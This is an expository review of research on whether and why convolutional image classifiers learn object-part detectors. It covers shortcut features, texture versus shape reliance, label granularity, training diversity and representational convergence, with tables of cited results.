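A few parts have much higher average precision (AP) than their size would suggest. Bicycle and motorbike wheels and people's heads cover only around 20% of the object, yet their AP is around 60. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how much these parts help distinguish the object's class from others.

The case is stronger if we look at how much the scores rise with depth. Since large parts already score well in layer 1, the rise from layer 1 to layer 5 is arguably a better measure of learning than the final score. These are the scores of the best filter combinations:

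| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 63.2 | 48.3 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 59.1 | 42.3 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 78.8 | 35.7 |
| Horse torso | 49.6 | 72.3 | 22.7 |
| Bottle body | 73.6 | 87.3 | 13.7 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list scores at every layer for 27 of the parts. The scores rise most for people's heads, bicycle wheels and cats' heads. All three are highly discriminative, and none is the largest part of its object. This supports the selection claim better than the correlation of 0.65 does. However, 27 parts are a small sample, and the score for a bottle's body had room to rise by at most 26 points.

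### When another cue is enough

A network may not learn a useful part if it has another way to get the right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give the example of a car, recognizable by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

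They analyse a simplified version with two features per class, which we can think of as wheels and headlights. In 80% of the images of a class both features are present, in 10% only the wheels are, and in 10% only the headlights. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights, which happen to favour one of the features, say the wheels.
2. It soon learns to use wheels and correctly classifies the 90% of images that contain them.
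3. These images then have almost no further influence on the weights, although most of them also contain headlights.
4. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network about headlights, so it memorizes them from irrelevant details.

The third step follows from the cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the strength with which an image pushes up the score for that class is

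|∂loss/∂score| = 1 − p

When the network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.99, that image has a fiftieth of the influence on training that it had at 0.5. The finished network classifies every training image correctly but only about 90% of new ones, because it fails on cars without visible wheels. Each feature has an even chance of being the one learned.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a more general version of this for a two-layer convolutional network and artificial data. Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in larger networks. They trained ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and heat maps showed that the networks used different regions to recognize the same cars. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, single networks of this design had an average accuracy of 71.7%. Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised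 accuracy to 76.9%, as one would expect if each had missed some useful features.

They also trained a single network to reproduce the averaged probabilities instead of the labels, and it reached 73.7% accuracy. A network of the same size can evidently learn more from the same photographs if the training target rewards it. An output such as "90% cat, 10% car" may show that a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes.

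The proof assumes that the features are equally easy to learn, which is unlikely for real parts. A bicycle's wheels are much larger than its saddle, so networks would probably learn wheels regardless of their random starting weights. The saddle would then add little, which is consistent with its AP of only 4.6. This could explain why the wheel is the only discriminative part of a bicycle, even though a saddle is also good evidence that the object is not a cat or a bottle.

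The amount of training data can change which feature a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports experiments in which networks switched from one of two competing features to the other as the training set grew. Making a feature less predictive made the switch happen earlier. A network might therefore ignore a part after training on a few thousand images but use it after training on a million.

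A network may also learn a feature without relying on it much. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks that seemed to depend heavily on a misleading cue, such as the background. Retraining only the last linear layer on a small set of images without this cue made them use the object itself, so the earlier layers must already have contained information about the object.

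But when the easier cue is always right, the network retains less of the other information. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the training images combined photographs of objects with handwritten digits that always matched the object's class. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the objects from 49.2% to only 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained without this shortcut. The network could still tell vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, so it had mainly lost the finer distinctions.

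Object parts are closer to the first case, because no part is visible in every photograph. The network may therefore contain usable information about some parts with low AP, especially if that information is spread over many filters.

### Useful pieces without names

The training loss does not favour parts that people have names for. About 30% of the discriminative filters respond consistently to something other than a named part or the background, mostly to a piece of a part or to several parts together. One filter for birds responds to the wing and tail. Another filter in layer 5 responds to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Perhaps it detects something they share, such as where an object touches the ground, but we have no name for such a part.

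Networks can classify many images correctly using pieces much smaller than most object parts. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that look at an image only through small patches. A BagNet combines the evidence for each class from every patch and ignores where the patches are. With patches 33 pixels across, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it performed about as well as AlexNet.

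BagNets match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet using patches of 17 × 17 pixels, which could show an eye or a few spokes, but not the whole wheel of a bicycle that fills the photograph. Classifying ImageNet at that accuracy therefore doesn't require detectors for large parts, yet AlexNet learned some. If "need" means that the task is impossible without parts, the task-demand hypothesis is false for AlexNet. The hypothesis has to mean that parts help a particular network lower its loss, which is harder to establish from the task alone. BagNets are much deeper than AlexNet, and may need that depth to classify this accurately from small patches.

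There is also direct evidence that networks don't divide objects where people do. When people search for a shape among similar ones, they find it harder to distinguish an intact object from one cut at a natural boundary between parts than from one cut elsewhere. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether the same is true of networks. They measured the distance between a layer's responses to the intact object and to each cut version, and computed

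index = (d_unnatural − d_natural) / (d_unnatural + d_natural)

A positive index means that the natural cut changes the responses less than the unnatural one, as it does for people. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the index was positive in the middle layers but negative in the later ones. A second test compared how well natural and unnatural parts explain the distances between whole objects. Natural parts had little advantage in this test, except briefly in the later layers, and the results were similar in a network with random weights. Jacob and colleagues concluded that VGG-16 does not systematically divide objects into natural parts, with or without training. AlexNet and three other trained networks gave the same overall result.

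This result doesn't rule out individual part detectors. The index uses all of a layer's units at once, so a handful of wheel or head filters would barely affect it. The test images were also artificial shapes, not photographs. But the result makes it unlikely that these networks divide objects mainly into named parts.

### Texture, local shape and arrangement

If a network could recognize a cat by its fur, it would have less need to learn parts such as ears and paws. Geirhos and colleagues drew attention to this possibility in 2019 with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, whereas people classified them by shape.

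Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the texture in these images still contained pieces of local shape, and that it had an unfair advantage because it also covered the background. Instead of making the two cues conflict, they removed one type of information at a time from ordinary photographs in 16 categories. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, with people for comparison:

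| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Tile size made a large difference for the ResNet-50 with basic training. In a 224-pixel image, the larger tiles are about 75 pixels across and the smaller ones about 37. The larger tiles can contain a whole head or wheel, and they are about as wide as the region that a layer-5 filter in AlexNet effectively responds to. The network seems to depend much more on pieces of roughly this size than on their arrangement. This fits well with the idea that it uses parts, although the tiles could equally preserve useful pieces that have no names. Smaller tiles also add more artificial edges, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

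Comparing texture with shape is more difficult, for the same reason that comparing large parts with small ones is. Shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how far each change to the images blurred the distinction between categories. They described the images with fixed, hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a change is then

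damage = 1 − J_changed / J_original

In one study, researchers suppressed texture by blurring images and shape by warping them. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded. However, blurring also weakens the edges of small parts such as eyes, and the measure of damage depends on hand-designed features. Whether networks rely more on texture or shape is still open, but the same method could be used to study parts by comparing the effects of hiding a torso and an ear, after adjusting for how much information each mask removes.

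The original test with conflicting cues is no more conclusive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that it measures only the balance between shape and texture. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A preference for texture therefore doesn't show that a network is bad at recognizing shapes or parts.

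The features a network relies on also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. Shuffling image tiles harmed the performance of the networks for everyday photographs most. Those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial images more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a residential area. This broadly agrees with the selection claim, since each network relied on features that seem useful for its images. However, the labels changed along with the images, and the experiment did not examine parts.

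A network may learn the pieces of an object without learning how they fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly. With the nine categories used, random guessing would do this about 1% of the time.

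ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs, and a vision transformer trained with labels succeeded on 23.6%. A SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained to match images with text, succeeded on 77.8%, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, trained without labels, succeeded on 61.1%. BagNets, which cannot use the arrangement of distant pieces, succeeded on between 1.4% and 5.5%.

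Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses. All the way to the last layer, ResNet-50's responses to two images made from the same pieces were more similar than its responses to two different pictures of the same animal. EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model, showed the same pattern in its early layers, but in its later layers the responses depended more on the category than on the pieces. ResNet-50 had apparently learned a lot about local pieces and little about their arrangement, even though the arrangement would help it tell a wolf from an elephant.

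Here again, a useful cue seems to go largely unlearned because other cues are enough for the training task. But the high-scoring models were also trained on different and usually much larger image collections, so the result doesn't show that labels are the cause. The pieces are also arbitrary squares, so a network that does poorly on this test could still have excellent detectors for heads and legs.

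## Separating the effect of the task from images, starting weights and architecture

In layer 5, the 2016 classification network scored about five points higher for parts than the scene network. Both networks started from random weights, so earlier training can't explain the gap. But ImageNet and Places differ in both their photographs and their labels, and either difference, or both, could have produced the gap.

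### An experiment that would decide it

Suppose every photograph in one collection had two labels, one for the main object and one for the type of scene. We could train one AlexNet on the object labels and another on the scene labels, with the same starting weights, the same photographs in the same order and the same number of updates. Any difference in part scores beyond the usual variation between training runs would then be due to the labels.

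The experiment would be more informative if it used both ImageNet and Places photographs. Object labels should give higher part scores on both collections if the labels affect those scores, and ImageNet photographs should give higher scores with either set of labels if the choice of photographs does.

One task may take longer to learn, so it would be best to score the networks at several points in training. The original networks also had different numbers of categories, 1,000 and 205. Merging the 1,000 object categories into about 205 groups would remove this difference.

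Nobody seems to have changed only the task, keeping the images, starting weights and architecture the same, and then measured object-part representations. The closest studies keep the images the same and change the labels, but they measure features other than parts.

### Changing only the labels

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used artificial images of objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNets and ResNet-50s from fixed starting weights to classify the shape, texture or colour. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to recover all three features from its upper layers.

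Training made the feature that a network had to name easier to recover, unless recovery was already perfect in the untrained network. It made the other two features harder to recover, though recovery stayed well above chance. The same pattern appeared in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which had the highest part scores in the 2016 study. Changing only the labels can therefore change what a probe finds in that layer.

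A second set of images was closer to objects with parts, because each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. A probe could identify either letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network to name either letter made the other harder to recover. However, the small letters gave no clue to the large one, unlike an object part such as a wheel, which is good evidence of a bicycle.

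Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that help predict the label. When shape and colour both predicted it perfectly, the networks represented colour much better than shape. When shape and texture did, they represented shape better. In both cases, the better-represented feature was the one that was easier to recover before training. When one feature was perfectly reliable and a second matched it only some of the time, training usually didn't make the second easier to recover. It helped slightly only when the match reached 90%. Training can therefore fail to make a part easier to recover, even when the part is useful for the task, if the network has a more reliable cue.

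*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 follow-up, adds that the order in which a network learns features biases how it represents them. Two features that matter equally to a task may therefore get unequal scores.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, ran a similar comparison with more realistic images. They used a 3D graphics engine to make images that each showed one of 548 object models, from 117 categories, at a random position and angle against a random background. The engine records how each image was made, so the same images could be used for several tasks. Some ResNets learned to name the object, and others to estimate its distance, position or rotation.

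They compared the networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its common linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' responses, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the networks' representations of the images differ at most by a rotation and a change of scale.

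The networks remained very similar until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, two networks trained for different tasks were often at least as similar as two networks trained for the same task from different random weights. Networks trained to estimate rotation differed most from the others.

This result is only weak evidence that the task hardly matters before the final layers, because CKA is a poor guide to part detectors. When Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's features, 80% of the distinct detectors disappeared, yet the CKA between the original and rotated layers would be exactly 1. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA and very different numbers of part units. CKA also covers every unit in a layer, so a few wheel filters would have little influence on it.

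Hermann and Lampinen found much larger differences between tasks. They measured how far apart each network's responses were for every pair of images, then correlated these distances between networks. Networks trained for different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. But the study examined only upper layers, where Xie and colleagues also found the most divergence. Its tasks also had less in common than those of Xie and colleagues. In its images, an object's shape did not predict its colour, whereas judging an object's rotation requires some information about what the object is.

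Neither study fully matches the experiment described above. Xie and colleagues trained each network until its performance stopped improving, so the number of updates could differ between tasks. Hermann and Lampinen trained all their networks for 90 passes through the images but kept the version of each with the best validation accuracy, which could come from different points in training.

### Coarse and fine labels

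Another way to change the task without changing the photographs is to make the labels more or less specific. Telling a great horned owl from other owls should require more knowledge of parts than telling a bird from a fish. If so, under the task-demand hypothesis, networks trained on more specific labels should learn more part detectors.

Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, relabelled 138,000 photographs of 500 animal species by genus, family, order and so on up to phylum. For each set of labels, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier, starting from ImageNet weights. They then mapped the image regions that supported each classifier's answer and drew a box around the strongest ones.

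With species labels, these boxes scored 60.2 for how well they matched the whole animal. Coarser labels raised the score by up to 5.1 points, but the score fell at the coarsest level. With phylum labels, the maps were scattered fragments, and Cole and colleagues suggest that the network was responding to general properties of the picture, such as whether it showed land or water.

With species labels, the boxes tended to be larger than the animal, and their size became more accurate as the labels became coarser. The boxes should have been too small if fine labels lower the score by making the network concentrate on a small distinctive part, such as the bill. This is evidence against a simple link between fine labels and attention to parts. It doesn't rule out a difference in part detectors, since a map that combines all the filters can hide what each one does. The ImageNet weights may also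 have supplied part detectors before the new training began.

Other studies suggest that fine labels lead networks to learn more features, but don't identify those features as parts. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) trained networks on the same images with either coarse or fine labels and tested them all on the coarse categories. Fine labels gave better accuracy, but the advantage shrank as the number of coarse categories rose from 5 to 20. The paper proposes that a network needs a certain number of features to do well on new images, and that having more coarse categories already makes it learn more features.

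*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) illustrates the idea with cats and dogs. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on a common feature such as ear shape. Training it on breed labels encourages it to learn rarer features too, because each is common within a particular breed.

If this is right, some of the gap between the 2016 classification and scene networks could come from the number of categories, which is part of the task. That would still be an effect of the task, but it would have little to do with whether the labels name objects or places. A network trained on 1,000 kinds of scene, for example, might develop more part detectors than one trained on 205.

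### Training on two tasks at once

A network trained on two tasks at once uses the same photographs and the same weights for both. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) describes a network trained to give every image a coarse and a fine label, with an adjustable weight on each loss. Increasing the weight on the fine-label loss improved the coarse classifier, but increasing the weight on the coarse-label loss made the fine classifier worse. So features learned for the fine labels were also useful for the coarse ones, but not the other way round.

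If naming objects requires finer detail than naming places, the parts a network learns for naming objects might also be finer. Testing this would require scoring the parts in a network trained on both tasks as the relative weight of the two losses changes.

Whole-network similarity would be a bad way to compare part representations. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a difficult one. By this measure, a network trained to report both features looked almost the same as one trained only on the easy feature, even though it had also learned the difficult one. A vision network trained on two tasks could similarly resemble a scene network while containing part detectors that the scene network lacks.

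How a network is trained can matter even when the labels are identical. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, June 2026) compared two ways of learning more than 7,000 tasks, such as recognizing fabric items or small animals. A multitask model had a separate output for each task. A meta-learning model saw a sequence of images with feedback and had to infer the current task from these examples.

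Both models received the same supervision, but the meta-learned features usually agreed better with people's judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. They also better predicted activity in high-level visual areas of the brain. The study measured similarity to human behaviour and brain activity, and did not measure whether the features represented object parts. Both models computed their image features with a frozen encoder followed by a learned linear layer, so training could reweight and recombine the encoder's existing features but not add new information about the image.

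When Demircan and colleagues replaced the high-level tasks with 499 tasks based on textures, repeated patterns and object parts, the features became less similar to human judgements. This may be because there were fewer tasks.

### Starting weights and fine-tuning

A network's starting weights can matter as much as its task. The detection network trained from scratch, for example, had a low part score.

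Many single units also keep the concept they learned in earlier training. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNets from ImageNet to Places, 54.4% of the layer-5 units kept their concept, and 52.7% did in the other direction. The fine-tuned networks classified almost as accurately as networks trained on the new task from scratch, and reached that accuracy sooner.

The units that changed often kept something of their old role. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

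| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

As the white-dog unit turned into a waterfall detector, its best label was first "white" and then "crystalline". Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. In the network trained on Places and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a unit that detected hair came to detect dogs early in the fine-tuning.

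The new task could explain these changes, but so could the new photographs. A cow detector helps a network recognize pastures, but one might form just because pasture photographs contain many cows. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a control. Units sometimes switched labels several times before settling, so some would probably change even if training continued on the original task. If we knew how many, we could attribute the rest to the new data and labels.

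Still, about half of the units kept a concept they had learned in training on a different task, with almost no loss of accuracy. A network's current task therefore doesn't determine which concepts its units represent, even when the network performs that task well.

### Changing the network while the task stays the same

Zhou and colleagues also trained variants of the scene AlexNet on the same photographs and labels. Without dropout, which silences units at random during training, the fully trained network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, but its accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalization also reduced the number of detectors without lowering accuracy.

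Tripling the filters in AlexNet's layer 5 to 768 added many new concepts, but increasing them further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help with the scene task. The second explanation would support the task-demand hypothesis. Widening a network trained on more scene categories could test that explanation.

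Deeper architectures generally have more distinct detectors in their last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects the number of units in the layer, which differs between architectures. As a share of all units in the layer, VGG had the most distinct detectors.

The choice of scene photographs also has an effect. The task is to name a place in both the 205-category and 365-category versions of Places, but Bau and colleagues report more detectors after training on the 365-category version, even though this newer version has fewer images (1.6 million, compared with 2.4 million).

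These counts cover all concepts, so we can't tell from them how much each setting changes the number of part units. They do show that comparisons between networks with different architectures are unreliable evidence about the effect of the task. The three main networks of 2016 avoid this problem because they are all AlexNets.

### Variety in the training images

Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed a rival to the task-demand hypothesis in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network develops interpretable features at a given level, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network can memorize a narrow set of images, but has to find features that generalize when the images keep changing.

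The researchers tested it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so they could vary how many levels a network trained on while keeping the game and the architecture the same. They trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how consistently each network's main features responded to the same relevant objects. The table gives averages of their published scores.

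| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels. The task was the same in every row, yet the share of interpretable features rose from under a fifth to more than four fifths. The ratings were rough, though. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess the number of levels, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

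Xie and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that variety in the training images matters. They trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation, using images from either one category of object or many. Although the networks weren't trained to name categories, a probe could recover the category better from the middle layers of those trained on many categories. Varying the object's horizontal position more also made position easier to recover from the middle layers of networks trained for other tasks. In networks trained to name categories, however, the last two layers contained less information about position when it varied more.

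So a network can learn things from the images that it doesn't need for predicting the labels, and the task seems to have more influence near the output. The same may be true of parts. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog in many poses, which might lead to detectors for heads and legs. Places contains the same kinds of furniture in many arrangements, which might lead to detectors for whole beds and lamps. The diversity hypothesis therefore predicts much the same difference between the two networks as the task-demand hypothesis. It would also help explain why detection training on the small PASCAL VOC dataset produced such a low part score.

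But diversity can't replace the task entirely. Hilton and colleagues point out that features must also be relevant to the task. When they varied the appearance of the objects in the game, their visualizations of the network's features did not improve, and they suggest that variety may matter only relative to what the task requires. The scene network's results also suggest that the task matters, because the correlation of 0.84 between how informative an object is and how many units detect it comes from comparing objects within one set of photographs.

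The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when only the variety of a part changes. For example, one could train two networks to name vehicles in computer-generated images, using a single wheel design for one network and hundreds for the other. Wheels would be equally reliable evidence for both networks, so better wheel detectors in the second would support the diversity hypothesis.

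### Convergence in large models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when their tasks and data differ. If that shared model includes object parts, the effect of the task should shrink as networks improve, and the differences between AlexNets would be a poor guide to current networks.

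To compare two networks, they took each image's k nearest neighbours according to each network and measured the overlap:

alignment = average over images of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that did poorly. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a learned linear connection. A network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places still performed well when combined this way, and the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

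Huh and colleagues' main argument for convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They acknowledge that this applies only to systems that have to do well on many tasks, so it gives no reason to expect a scene AlexNet and an object AlexNet, each trained for one task, to learn the same parts. The similarity they report between vision and language models is also low, reaching at most 0.16 out of a possible 1.

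Replies from 2026 have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more similar by chance. CKA tends to be above zero even for unrelated representations, and the excess grows with the number of units relative to the number of images. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers further inflates the similarity of deep networks, because they have more pairs to choose from.

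They corrected for this by shuffling the images in one network's data, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the growth in CKA with model size disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, although its chance level is much lower to begin with. For unrelated networks it is

expected overlap = k / (n − 1)

or about 1% with 10 neighbours among 1,000 images. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which images are close together, but not on how close they are.

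Their correction is also relevant to the synthetic-image experiment, which used CKA on 2,000 images. Chance similarity may have raised all of the experiment's scores. It would have raised them about equally for pairs of networks trained on the same task and pairs trained on different tasks, so it probably doesn't explain why the two kinds of pair had similar scores. But it could make a real difference between them harder to see.

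*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the studies disagree partly because they use different standards of similarity. It also reports that the training procedure and objective determine which of these standards independently trained models reliably meet. If so, models can converge to some extent even if the task has a lasting effect. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity depends on the test images as well as the models, and that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging to.

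*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't establish that two models represent the same things, and calls for analyzing what models do with their representations. For object parts, this would mean disabling the supposed wheel features in each model and checking whether the model gets worse at recognizing bicycles.

Models that agree about whole images may still represent parts differently. Two models could both place a bicycle photograph next to other bicycle photographs, one by recognizing wheels and the other by recognizing the overall outline. DINOv3 and PEcore classify ImageNet photographs about equally well but differ greatly in point matching, which suggests that such differences persist, although a fair test of convergence on parts would compare each model at its best layer.
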